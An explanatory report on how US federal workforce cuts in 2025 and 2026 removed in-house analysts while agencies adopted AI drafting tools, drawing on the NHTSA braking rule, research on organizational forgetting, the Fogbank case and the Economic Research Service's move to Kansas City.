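# Cuts to US government analysts and the adoption of AI, 2025 to 2026

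## What in-house analysts do for the US government

The US government employs economists, statisticians, scientists, intelligence analysts and policy analysts mainly to make judgments that other people will act on, in the form of estimates, forecasts or evaluations. Since January 2025 the government has lost a large share of its civilian staff, including many of these analysts, while agencies have given the remaining staff AI tools that draft, summarize and answer questions. It is unclear who can still tell whether the tools' output is right.

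Analytic staff is the general name for in-house analysts. An agency has in-house judgment when its analytic staff can reach a conclusion, or test someone else's, without relying on an outside supplier.

### Four kinds of analytic work

Economists who write regulatory cost-benefit analyses estimate a rule's costs and benefits. They give dollar values where they can and describe the rest in words, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) explains. One example is the analysis of the 2024 rule requiring automatic emergency braking on new cars.

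A chemical toxicity assessment is narrower. Scientists first identify which harms a chemical can credibly cause, then work out how the harm grows with the dose. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done this through its Integrated Risk Information System program. Other EPA offices combine the resulting toxicity values with their own estimates of how much of the chemical reaches people. According to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, state and tribal agencies and foreign governments also use the assessments, so a mistake in one can affect decisions well outside the EPA.

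Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produce the monthly jobs estimate. They survey about 121,000 businesses and government agencies and typically release a preliminary figure within three weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*. BLS revises the figure in each of the next two months as late answers come in, and recalibrates the whole series once a year. Newly opened firms are not yet on the list from which BLS draws its sample, so it uses a statistical model to estimate the jobs that new and closing businesses create and destroy, and adds the result to the survey figure.

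A national intelligence estimate is a written judgment by the intelligence agencies on a foreign question, such as whether a government is building a nuclear weapon. To prepare one, analysts weigh intercepted messages, satellite images and reports from human sources, which may conflict or be deceptive. They state how likely they think a conclusion is and how confident they are in it. Agencies that disagree can record a dissent.

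Some errors in these products are found much sooner than others. Late survey answers begin to correct a jobs figure within a month. The October 2002 estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons was not shown to be wrong until inspectors searched the country after the invasion. An error in a toxicity value may never be found, since a doctor can seldom trace one patient's cancer to one chemical. When a mistake would take a long time to show up, the main protection is review by a second person who knows the subject.

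### A regulatory analysis from data to signature

The braking rule came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the Transportation Department that sets vehicle safety standards. Congress had ordered such a rule in November 2021, which left the staff to decide how strict the standard should be and to estimate what it would achieve.

NHTSA's analysts started from crash records. The agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports that nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019 killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000. In the same year, 6,272 pedestrians died in crashes. About 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happened in the dark, so NHTSA required the braking systems to avoid pedestrians in dark test conditions.

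Next the analysts needed a baseline, an estimate of what would happen without the rule. Twenty manufacturers had already promised to fit low-speed braking systems, and about 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had some system of the kind. Crediting the rule with every crash those systems prevent would have counted benefits the country was already getting, while assuming that carmakers would do the rest unprompted would have left hardly any benefit to count. NHTSA chose a baseline between the two. Its staff reasoned that the voluntary promise covered only low speeds, while the vast majority of deaths occur above 25 miles per hour. They also considered stability control and rear visibility, two earlier technologies that had reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while the agency promoted them through its consumer ratings. They acknowledged that this experience may be a poor guide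 to how fast pedestrian braking would spread, because it protects someone outside the car.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, had estimated that existing systems cut front-to-rear crashes by half and pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. But the new standard demanded more than many existing systems could do, and systems may perform differently on a street than on a test track with a mannequin. To estimate how well the required systems would work, someone has to decide how far results from one setting apply to another. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries or make them less severe each year.

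NHTSA estimated the cost at about $354 million a year, or around $23 per vehicle, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024). That works out to a little under $1 million per life saved, not counting injuries prevented. To compare lives with dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, though choosing that value also takes judgment.

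Reviewers then check the draft. Under the Transportation Department's standing procedures, set out in the August 2026 text of the eCFR's *General rulemaking procedures*, a quality officer first checks the draft for technical soundness and lawyers check its legal basis. Offices under the Secretary of Transportation, including those for policy, budget and law, then normally have seven days to comment, and the agency has 14 days to revise. These offices can question an assumption in a week but can hardly rebuild an estimate, so they depend heavily on the people who made it.

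Once the Secretary approves a significant rule, it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a small group inside the White House budget office. *Executive Order #12866*, signed by President Clinton in 1993, requires agencies to send this office estimates of the costs and benefits of any rule with an annual effect of $100 million or more, and of reasonable alternatives. President Biden doubled the threshold in 2023, but the department's 2026 procedures use $100 million again. The braking rule exceeded both thresholds. The office normally has 90 days to review a rule. In October 2025 its acting head cut that to 28 days for some deregulatory proposals, and to 14 days when the rule they target is considered unlawful, according to Yahoo News' *The Peak of Trump's Fact-Free Vendetta Against Regulation* (2025), a critical commentary. It quotes the Rutgers scholar Stuart Shapiro,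 who argued that the change amounts to telling the office to ignore evidence that deregulation is costly.

The public then comments on the proposed rule. NHTSA published its proposal in June 2023 and received more than 1,000 comments. Under the department's eCFR procedures, staff must respond to each significant issue and explain any significant change. To do this, they must be able to tell objections that expose a real mistake from those that merely suit the commenter. The department and the White House then review the revised rule and its analysis again, and the Secretary, a political appointee, gives final approval. The analysis is one input to that decision, alongside the statute and the administration's priorities.

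The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, provides one more check after publication. It reported on the braking rule 15 days after the rule appeared, but it was assessing whether NHTSA had completed the required procedural steps, and it repeated NHTSA's own figures for the costs and the lives saved. Few people who handled the document, other than the original analysts and the White House economists, could judge whether 362 was a good estimate.

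### Why keep the work in-house

The government could buy all of this analysis from outside, and it already buys a lot. Lisa Robinson, a Harvard specialist in benefit-cost analysis, has worked as a consultant to federal agencies, devised methods for several of them to value reductions in the risk of death, and co-written the health department's guidelines for regulatory analysis. The argument for a permanent staff is that the government should have one in addition to consultants.

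Part of the case for in-house analysts is their independence. Carmakers know better than anyone what a braking system costs, but they also have to install it. When NHTSA left its braking rule largely unchanged in November 2024, the head of the carmakers' trade association called it "a disastrous decision", and the association sued in January 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). NHTSA could answer the industry's objections with its own track tests, in which many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided both the car ahead and the pedestrian mannequin. Its position would have been weaker if it had needed to rely on evidence from the industry, or from a consultant with carmakers among its clients.

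Rules also stay in force after the people who wrote them leave. The lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025, and in March 2026 the department told the court that it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years, according to Harris and colleagues. Whoever drafts that proposal needs to know which parts of the standard were hard to meet and why the first team chose its deadline. Some of this is in the files, but the rest is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not recorded and often cannot fully put into writing.

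The White House budget office tells analysts in Circular A-4, the government's manual for regulatory analysis, that they "cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula" and need "competent professional judgment". Robinson (2025) argues in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that people acquire this judgment through long hands-on practice and coaching by experts, and that universities seldom teach regulatory analysis for more than a few sessions. If so, an agency that loses its senior analysts also loses the people who could train their replacements, and a better manual will not make up for that.

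Agencies need expertise even to buy analysis from others. The Transportation Department's procedures direct an agency that lacks the data for an estimate to commission studies, at least for rules it is not required to issue. Someone at the agency must then define the question, notice if the contractor has chosen a baseline that makes the result look better than it is, and send back a bad report. An agency without anyone who can do this has to trust the report, and the same is true when an AI tool writes the draft.

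### The case against

Critics reply that in-house analysts are often neither neutral nor thorough. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) relies on work by the economist Casey Mulligan, who found that four large regulators left out $16 of costs for every dollar they reported. Mulligan says this is because agencies tend to count paperwork hours and neglect wider economic effects. The ratio depends on Mulligan's own estimate of the missing costs, but the complaint is not new. In *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg*, written for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Crews (2023) wrote of a "pro-regulatory bias" in the federal government and wanted to replace the weighing of net benefits with budgets that cap regulatory costs.

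Robinson does not object to benefit-cost analysis, but she notes in *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, that only about half of the major rules subject to the requirement come with estimates of both benefits and costs. Agencies are supposed to produce full-length analyses like the one behind the braking rule, but they often do not.

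If the fault lies with career staff who lean toward regulation, outside analysts might correct them and a smaller staff might do less damage. Robinson instead points to politics, because an agency that analyzes its options carefully risks finding a better one than the administration's favorite. That pressure can come from either party. In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, published in a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) complain that the current administration has told agencies to repeal rules without regard to benefits and costs. Cutting analysts does not reduce that pressure, and it leaves fewer people to notice the gaps that Mulligan describes.

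The complaints about slowness, duplication and cost are harder to answer. The braking rule took two and a half years from statute to final text, and most carmakers don't have to comply until September 2029, nearly eight years after Congress acted. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, notes that these analyses often go through several layers of review inside and outside the agency, and some of that review is surely duplicated. Agencies also have to pay permanent staff between projects, when a contract would have ended.

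### How federal staff leave

Most career employees have legal protection against dismissal, so how they leave affects which knowledge goes with them. A reduction in force is the legal procedure for laying off federal employees by abolishing their positions, and it can remove a whole office at once. Probationary employees, who have fewer protections, are those recently hired or promoted, and they can include experienced staff who have just changed jobs. The deferred resignation program of 2025 let employees resign and stay on paid leave for some months, so those who left, more than their managers, decided what expertise the agency would lose. Detailees are on loan from other agencies, which can recall them, so an office that relies on detailees can empty without any layoffs.

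### What a language model does

A generative AI tool in a government office is software that drafts text, summarizes documents or answers questions for staff. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model writes by repeating that prediction. Developers train it further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. Current tools can also search documents and run calculations, and the best carry out long technical tasks well.

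Language models can still make false statements in fluent prose, because they produce true and false sentences by the same process. References to journal articles follow a standard format, so a model trained on millions of them can write a convincing reference to an article that doesn't exist. Searching real documents reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. For example, a tool that relied on the Congressional Research Service's October 2024 summary, which was accurate when it was published, would report a $200 million threshold for regulatory analysis that no longer applies.

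Errors of judgment are harder to spot than false references. If a model drafted the braking analysis and credited the rule with every crash that existing systems already prevent, the tables would add up and the text would read well, but the estimate of lives saved would be far too high. Agencies usually guard against this with a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve the output before it takes effect. That person has to know that most new cars already had such systems and resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

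## What earlier cuts showed about lost expertise

Organizations lost knowledge through layoffs, retirements and relocations long before 2025, and economists have tried to measure how fast it disappears. Most of their measurements come from factories, which only partly resemble analysis offices. Government cases are more relevant but usually provide less data. The exception is the 2019 move of an Agriculture Department research agency to Kansas City, for which auditors tracked the agency's publications and its staff's length of service.

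### Knowledge that people cannot write down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, for instance, but can't explain how. In an earlier book, he described a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs, while the radiologist talks about details of the lungs. After weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see those details too, a skill the student would not have learned from a textbook alone.

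An economist who has worked with one survey for ten years may suspect that a figure is wrong before finding the reason, and will struggle to convey that instinct in a handover note. AI tools built to store staff knowledge can use only what people have written or said.

### Measuring organizational forgetting

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright noticed that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20 percent each time total output doubled. This learning curve gives a plane built ten years ago the same weight as one built last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), which examined American shipyards during the Second World War. They used this model:

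K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K is the yard's stock of experience, q(t) is the number of ships it finishes in month t, and λ is the share of the previous month's stock that it retains. If λ is 1, the yard keeps all its experience and the formula gives the ordinary learning curve. If λ is below 1, the yard loses some experience every month and has to keep building ships to replace it. Economists call this loss organizational forgetting. It can happen because people leave, even if no individual forgets anything.

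If work stops, q is zero, and after a year the yard has λ¹² of its experience left. With λ at 0.96, that is about 61 percent, and half the experience is gone after 17 months. With λ at 0.75, only about 3 percent is left after a year, and half is gone in two and a half months. The value of λ also limits how much experience a busy yard can build up. At a constant monthly output, K levels off at q/(1−λ), which is 25 months' worth of output when λ is 0.96 and four months' worth when it is 0.75.

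Argote and her colleagues put λ at roughly 0.75 for the shipyards. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated 0.96 for the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of these planes between 1970 and 1984, at a rate of 4 to 42 a year. By the 112th plane, the labor needed had fallen to about a sixth of what the first one took. It then rose, even though the total number built kept growing. An ordinary learning curve cannot produce such a rise, and allowing λ to fall below 1 accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation that the curve had left unexplained.

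Benkard thought turnover caused much of the loss of experience. Workers whom Lockheed laid off in slow years often did not come back. The union contract also gave existing employees first claim on vacancies, so one opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. In Benkard's estimates, labor per plane is proportional to experience to the power of −0.63. A company that stopped for a year and kept 61 percent of its experience would therefore need about 36 percent more labor for its next plane.

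Later researchers challenged both estimates. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget*, Thompson (2007) used primary records in the National Archives to allow for changes in the mix of ships the yards built. This made the estimated forgetting much smaller, and Thompson concluded that it "may well be zero". For aircraft, Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski argued that parts shortages and strikes explain much of what looked like forgetting, as Clement (2011) reports in *Is forgetting a problem*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on costs at McDonnell Douglas, and the three economists compared its MD-80 with the L-1011, made by its rival Lockheed. At both companies, costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal.

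This weakens the case for rapid forgetting, but it does not show what happens when staff leave permanently. Strikers come back, and managers and supervisors at these companies kept working on the production line during the strikes. Kleiner and his colleagues also had no data on parts shortages for the L-1011 and had to use a substitute.

*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) tracked individual workers on ambulance crews that responded to injuries in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. It found that turnover contributed twice as much to organizational forgetting as the fading of individual paramedics' skills. The paper also pointed out that estimates based on company totals are weaker because, without records for each worker, researchers have to assume that the experience of people who quit is worth as much to the company as that of people who stayed.

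That assumption matters when a large part of a staff leaves at once. In the shipyard model, experience declines at the same monthly rate whether nobody resigns or half the workforce leaves in one day. In practice, people who leave take their experience with them that day, except for what they have recorded or taught to others. A value of λ estimated from a factory with steady turnover would therefore understate the immediate loss from a mass departure.

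### Why an analysis office may differ

Benkard doubted that forgetting is important in every industry. The industries where researchers had found it by then were labor-intensive, relied on learning by individual workers and had fairly high turnover. Analysis offices are also labor-intensive and rely on individual learning, but in normal times many of their staff stay for years. The offices also mainly produce documents, so they keep a better record of their work than a shipyard does.

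Among the workplaces where economists have measured knowledge loss, the closest to an office of government analysts is an architectural engineering firm. Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks (2008) analyzed seven years of the firm's project data in *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services*. They found virtually no loss of knowledge, and the firm learned faster as it gained experience. Engineers, like analysts, leave behind calculations and reports that a successor can study. If federal offices work the same way, ordinary turnover may do them little harm. But the study covers only one firm, and it offers little evidence about an office that loses half its people within a year.

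Other differences make losses harder to see in an analysis office. Lockheed could count the hours that went into each plane, and a badly built plane would fail inspection. An analysis office can issue as many reports as before while the judgments in them get worse. An economist who worked through the last major drought may also have little use for that experience until the next one, and a yearly count of publications would not reflect its value.

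Analysts' knowledge may also be hard to transfer from one subject to another. Benkard found that experience building one version of the L-1011 was only about 70 percent as useful for building another, which the same plants produced at the same time. That figure applies only to aircraft, but if skills transfer imperfectly between two nearly identical planes, managers should be cautious about assuming that a specialist in crop insurance can take over food safety.

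### The federal downsizing of the 1990s

In September 1993 the National Performance Review, the Clinton administration's project to streamline the government, recommended cutting 252,000 federal positions. GAO noted that the plan targeted "management control" jobs, such as those of managers and supervisors. Congress then passed the Federal Workforce Restructuring Act of 1994, which lowered the ceiling on executive branch positions from 2.08 million in fiscal year 1994 to 1.88 million in 1999, as GAO's Timothy Bowling told Congress in *Federal Downsizing* (1996). Agencies outside the Defense Department could pay employees up to $25,000 to leave.

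Between fiscal years 1993 and 1997 the federal workforce shrank by nearly 300,000 people, or 13.8 percent, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (1999). The civilian payroll still rose by 9.3 percent, to $102.4 billion. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, judged in *Downsizing in the Federal Government* that agencies had been "highly successful" at reducing their numbers.

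Agencies were less successful at choosing who left. The buyouts were meant to reduce the number of supervisors, but in a longer report of August 1996, also called *Federal Downsizing*, GAO found that the share of management positions had not changed significantly, partly because agencies seldom directed the offers at managers. GAO also found that 72 percent of the buyouts went to people taking regular or early retirement. Some of them may have put off leaving until the money was available.

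Most agencies told GAO that buyouts were an effective way to shrink, but that they had also lost corporate memory and expertise through downsizing. A year earlier, some agencies had told GAO that they were coping well by automating more work and moving staff around, while others described backlogs, worse service and lost expertise. The agencies' own accounts show that managers noticed a loss, but give little idea of its size or of which kinds of work suffered most. GAO found that agencies that planned their buyouts had better results.

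### Fogbank

An agency may not discover what knowledge it has lost until it needs it again. In the 1980s the United States made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76 nuclear warhead, which submarines carry on Trident missiles. It later closed the production plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, needed more Fogbank when it set out to refurbish them. Engineers and scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, spent several years trying to duplicate the material without success, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*.

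Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes a March 2009 GAO report, which explained that NNSA "had kept few records of the process" and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. GAO put the resulting cost overrun at $69 million.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group, disputed that lost expertise explained the trouble with making Fogbank, arguing that GAO had found a badly managed program. An NNSA spokesman also denied that the department had lost crucial skills. But in answers that the center published, NNSA acknowledged that the retirement of experienced staff had made it harder to restart production. Bad management and lost knowledge are compatible explanations, since GAO's complaint was that NNSA had mishandled Fogbank's manufacture, one of the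 program's biggest risks.

NNSA eventually recovered the ability to make the material, with help from other nuclear facilities and commercial companies. It said the new material was as good as the original or better. An organization can therefore relearn a lost technique if it has enough money and time. But NNSA could check the new material against the old, and analysts seldom have that advantage. An office relearning how to estimate the benefits of a safety rule has nothing equivalent to test its estimates against.

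### The Economic Research Service's move to Kansas City

The Economic Research Service (ERS) is a closer precedent for the 2025 cuts because its main product is analysis. Its economists study subjects such as farm trade, nutrition and the rural economy. ERS is one of the government's statistical agencies, which as a group lost staff again starting in 2025.

In August 2018 the Agriculture Department announced that it would move ERS out of Washington, along with the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), which awards research grants. According to GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022), the department wanted to attract and keep qualified staff, bring the agencies closer to the people they served and spend less on pay and rent. The department chose the Kansas City region in June 2019. Employees then had about four months, until September 30, to decide whether to move or leave.

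The department expected to save more than $300 million over 15 years, according to an earlier GAO review of the decision. The Agricultural and Applied Economics Association, a professional society, included the value of the research that departing employees would no longer do and concluded that the move would instead cost between $83 million and $182 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO later found that the department had left the cost of attrition out of its cost-benefit analysis, Government Executive (2023) reported. Much of the disagreement over whether the move would save money came from whether lost expertise was counted as a cost.

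Supporters of relocating the USDA research agencies thought the loss of expertise would be small and brief. In Illinois Public Media's *Critics Of Relocating USDA Research Agencies Point To Brain Drain*, Senator Roy Blunt of Missouri argued that local resources would more than make up for losing people who were "well along in their career anyway". Tom Bewick, a NIFA program leader who had agreed to move, said in the same report that "all of that expertise" was gone.

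An estimated 121 permanent employees left ERS in fiscal year 2019, and by July 2020 it had only about 150. Then it began to refill its positions. GAO's counts for permanent full-time staff at the end of each fiscal year, which falls on September 30, are as follows:

| ERS staff | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All permanent full-time staff | 273 | 210 | 193 | 246 |
| Economists | 165 | 131 | 129 | 168 |
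| Managers and supervisors | 32 | 27 | 20 | 31 |
| Staff with more than two years at ERS | 229 | 177 | 88 | 83 |

Two years after the move, ERS had slightly more economists than before it. By June 2022 its total staff had reached 285. But the number of people with more than two years at the agency had fallen by almost two-thirds, and it was still falling slightly in 2021 as new hires filled vacancies. These experienced employees made up 84 percent of the staff before the move and 34 percent afterward.

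GAO measured time at the agency, so some of the newcomers may have had long careers elsewhere. They would still have had to learn how ERS's data and models worked, with fewer colleagues to teach them. The recovery in numbers also looks smaller when compared with 2015, when ERS employed 194 economists. Their number was already declining before the department announced the move.

ERS issued fewer research reports and journal articles in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and agency officials blamed the loss of staff. The number of journal articles dropped by more than half, according to *Moving USDA research units from D.C. to K.C. made them less productive* (2023), a news summary of GAO's findings. By fiscal year 2021, the number of research reports had returned to about its level in the years before the move.

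The number of outlook reports never fell. The law requires ERS to produce them, and officials put them ahead of other work. A reader who relied only on these reports could have missed that the agency had lost half its staff.

The recovery in output is evidence against the gloomier predictions, but it is weaker evidence that ERS's judgment had recovered, because GAO counted reports without assessing their quality. Research can also take years to publish, so some of the work published in 2021 may have begun under people who had since left. More than a year after the move, KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence* reported that some farmers had less confidence in the agencies' work. That could reflect a drop in quality or the bad publicity.

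NIFA offers the best evidence that new staff can match the people they replace. For grant proposals submitted in fiscal year 2019, the median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. NIFA then handled the next year's proposals faster than those of any of the previous five years, though by the end of fiscal year 2021 about 79 percent of its staff had been there for two years or less. NIFA officials cautioned that changes in regulations and procedures also affect the timing. Grant processing follows set steps that newcomers can learn from instructions, so it is more likely to recover quickly than economic research. The figures measure how quickly NIFA paid out the money, not whether it chose equally good projects.

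Both agencies recovered by hiring. ERS took on 137 permanent employees in fiscal years 2020 and 2021. From late 2021 the department let some recruits work from anywhere, and NIFA officials said this seemed to bring in more candidates. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs between August 2021 and May 2022. Officials told GAO that hiring had been slower at first because too few managers were left to help decide whom to hire.

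## How the workforce shrank from January 2025, and how much expertise left

Nearly every agency lost staff at once in 2025, whereas the Agriculture Department's earlier move of two agencies to Kansas City did not affect the rest of the government. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counted nearly 378,000 departures from 22 large agencies that year, against about 127,000 hires, and all 22 shrank. Resignations and retirements made up 83 percent of the departures, and formal layoffs about 2 percent.

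### The resignation offer

On January 28, 2025, eight days after President Trump took office, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) emailed federal employees an offer titled "A Fork in the Road". Anyone who resigned by February 6 could keep full pay and benefits until September 30 (Economic Policy Institute, *Offering deferred resignation to federal employees*, 2025). Agencies put those who accepted on paid leave in the meantime, and people about to retire could stay on the payroll until the end of December. Elon Musk, who then led the administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), introduced the program and modeled it on his job cuts at Twitter (Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh, *‘Dumbsizing’*, 2026).

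Unions sued, and a federal judge suspended the deadline on February 6. A ruling on February 13 let the offer go ahead, but doubts about its legality remained. Congress caps ordinary federal buyouts at $25,000. A typical employee who accepted the offer would collect far more than that in salary between February and September, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication. People who take ordinary buyouts must also repay the money if they return to government within five years, unless OPM waives the rule, but OPM had promised that resigning under this offer would not affect later applications for federal jobs.

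Some agencies revived the offer in April, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. OPM was still making the offer to staff in its own healthcare and insurance division in July 2026 (Heckman, 2026, *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*).

Managers had some say over who left, since agencies cancelled some approved deferred resignations to avoid critical vacancies. Agencies approved about 144,000 of these resignations in the first half of 2025, but only about 129,000 people at the 22 agencies GAO reviewed had left under the program by early January 2026. The gap also includes employees who changed their minds, turned out to be ineligible or left through a different program. The latest government-wide count, in OPM's *Workforce Changes* (2026), is 141,084.

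### Dismissals, layoffs and the hiring freeze

The administration also told agencies to identify probationary employees they did not want to keep, and agencies began dismissing them in February 2025. Federal courts in Maryland and California paused the dismissals and ordered about 20 agencies to take people back. A federal appeals court and the Supreme Court then put those orders on hold. In September 2025 the appeals court found that the states that brought the Maryland case had no standing to sue. That same month, the California court ruled that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to fire their probationary staff. The government's appeal of that ruling was still open when GAO reported in June 2026.

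Agencies told GAO that they dismissed almost 6,700 probationary employees in 2025. The Partnership for Public Service's *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE* (2025) pointed out that outsiders had trouble checking such numbers because OPM had moved performance-based firings into a category called "other separations", which also included deaths. GAO could not tell how many of the dismissed employees were new recruits and how many were experienced people who had just become supervisors. *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit* (Bogardus, 2026) reported GAO's finding that probationary employees left at a higher rate than the workforce as a whole.

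An executive order in February 2025 required agencies to prepare for reductions in force. A California court paused large-scale layoffs at about 20 agencies until the Supreme Court lifted the pause. The administration then tried to lay off roughly 4,000 more people during the government shutdown that fall, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*. The California court blocked those layoffs on October 15. In November Congress cancelled them and barred new ones through January 30, 2026.

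Layoffs removed 6,331 people from GAO's 22 agencies, nearly all at the Departments of Education, Health and Human Services, and State. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (2026) puts the total at 10,436, including layoffs at the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID). Agencies had laid off no more than 300 people in any of the previous ten fiscal years. Layoffs can damage expertise out of proportion to their number, because closing a whole office leaves no colleagues to take over its unfinished work.

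Trump had also frozen most civilian hiring, with exemptions for areas such as immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. As of June 2026, the freeze had no end date. Another order in October 2025 required agencies to submit annual staffing plans to OPM and the White House budget office. The Partnership counted 122,598 hires in the administration's first year, about half the usual number, most of them at the defense, veterans and homeland security departments.

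### The argument over savings

OPM defends the cuts mainly on financial grounds, and on its website compares them to an investment of $9.5 billion that returns more than $40 billion every year. The $9.5 billion works out to about $67,000 for each of the 141,084 people who took the resignation offer, which is plausible for several months of paid leave. But $40 billion a year would be about $284,000 per person, well above what a typical federal employee costs in pay and benefits. The $40 billion is more plausible as the saving from the whole net reduction in the workforce, at about $155,000 per job. Some of the people who left would have retired or quit anyway, so much of the saving would come from leaving their jobs empty.

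Moynihan and colleagues estimate that paying people not to work cost slightly more, over $10 billion. The government would still recover that money quickly if the jobs stay empty. Whether the public gains depends on the value of the work no longer being done, which was also the main disagreement about the move to Kansas City.

The 22 agencies in GAO's report shrank by 11.3 percent in about a year. Supporters can cite the Clinton administration's slightly larger cut as a precedent, but that cut took four years, which left much more time for handing over work.

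The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, objects that Congress had provided money for these employees and never approved the cuts. It also found that the losses did not match the president's plans. Trump's 2026 budget, published in May 2025, proposed about 140,000 fewer positions, or 6 percent. By November the workforce had shrunk by nearly 10 percent. The budget would have let the Commerce Department grow by 1 percent and the Transportation Department by 2 percent, but Commerce had shrunk by 14 percent and Transportation by 7 percent. The budget counts full-time equivalents, in which two half-time employees make one, while OPM counts people, but that difference is too small to explain the gaps. One would expect such gaps from a program that let employees choose whether to leave.

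OPM's director, Scott Kupor, acknowledged in September 2025 that resignations had cut too deeply into some agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Chief Says Resignations Cut Too Deep for Some Agencies*. The Labor Department was then considering cancelling about 100 deferred resignations in important roles. Kupor said such reversals were very few compared with the roughly 150,000 people who had accepted the offer to resign.

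### Whether people left voluntarily

When Senate Democrats criticized the resignation program in the summer of 2025, Kupor (2025) replied in *What They Got Wrong About the Deferred Resignation Program* that it was voluntary, "respectful" and "humane", and had given employees eight months of paid leave. These claims have some merit. Only about 6 percent of the workforce took the offer, so employees could clearly refuse it, and those who accepted received much more than an ordinary buyout would have paid. Those who already planned to retire in 2025 got several months of salary without having to work.

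But the email that made the offer also warned that "the majority of federal agencies are likely to be downsized" and that a substantial number of employees could be furloughed or lose their protection against dismissal. Moynihan and colleagues read this as a threat that employees who didn't take the paid leave might be fired later. *Trauma, Not Dignity* (2026), an earlier version of their essay, quotes Alex Snider, who worked at the General Services Administration. In February 2025 Snider described repeated reminders that there would be no extensions, and an order to return to the office that upended the lives of people who had arranged to work remotely.

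In 2026, Hollibaugh and Resh led a survey asking former employees how they saw their departures. They worked with the Accountability and Reform Research Consortium, a research network linked to the Volcker Alliance, a nonprofit that supports public service. According to IFPTE's *2026 Federal Employee Exit Survey* (2026), the union's invitation to former civil servants, the questionnaire was confidential and unpaid, took 16 to 20 minutes, and let people skip any question. Unions and other partner organizations distributed the links, and the researchers could record which link each person used.

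*'Exit survey' of former feds finds fears of civil service politicization* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that many respondents said they had felt forced to resign. Many were also willing to return to their old agencies, which suggests that they had not simply wanted to leave.

People chose whether to take the survey, and they heard about it through organizations that support civil servants, so those with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. The responses are good evidence that many employees felt coerced, but estimating what share of the 141,084 did would require a random sample of everyone who left.

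Personnel records don't reliably show how many people left because of warnings about layoffs. GAO's tables list only 2,235 people as having resigned or retired to avoid a demotion, termination or similar action, but someone who left because of a general warning would probably be recorded as an ordinary deferred resignation.

Agencies laid off only about 10,000 people in the first year, so most people who resigned for fear of a layoff would have kept their jobs, though they could not have known this in February 2025. But the administration might have laid off many more people if fewer had resigned.

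The pressure also affected which skills the government lost. Moynihan and colleagues point out that the offer did not distinguish between good and bad performers, and argue that people with marketable skills were more likely to accept because they expected to find other work. They base this prediction on economic theory and do not test it. The offer also appealed to people near retirement, who may know their agency's data and history best.

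### Why published totals differ

Estimates of how many people the government lost range from about 220,000 to nearly 390,000. Much of the difference comes from whether the estimate subtracts new hires. GAO counted 377,722 departures, and subtracting 127,360 hires leaves a net loss of about 250,000. GAO's own net figure is 255,971, and most of the remaining difference comes from employees moving between paid and unpaid status.

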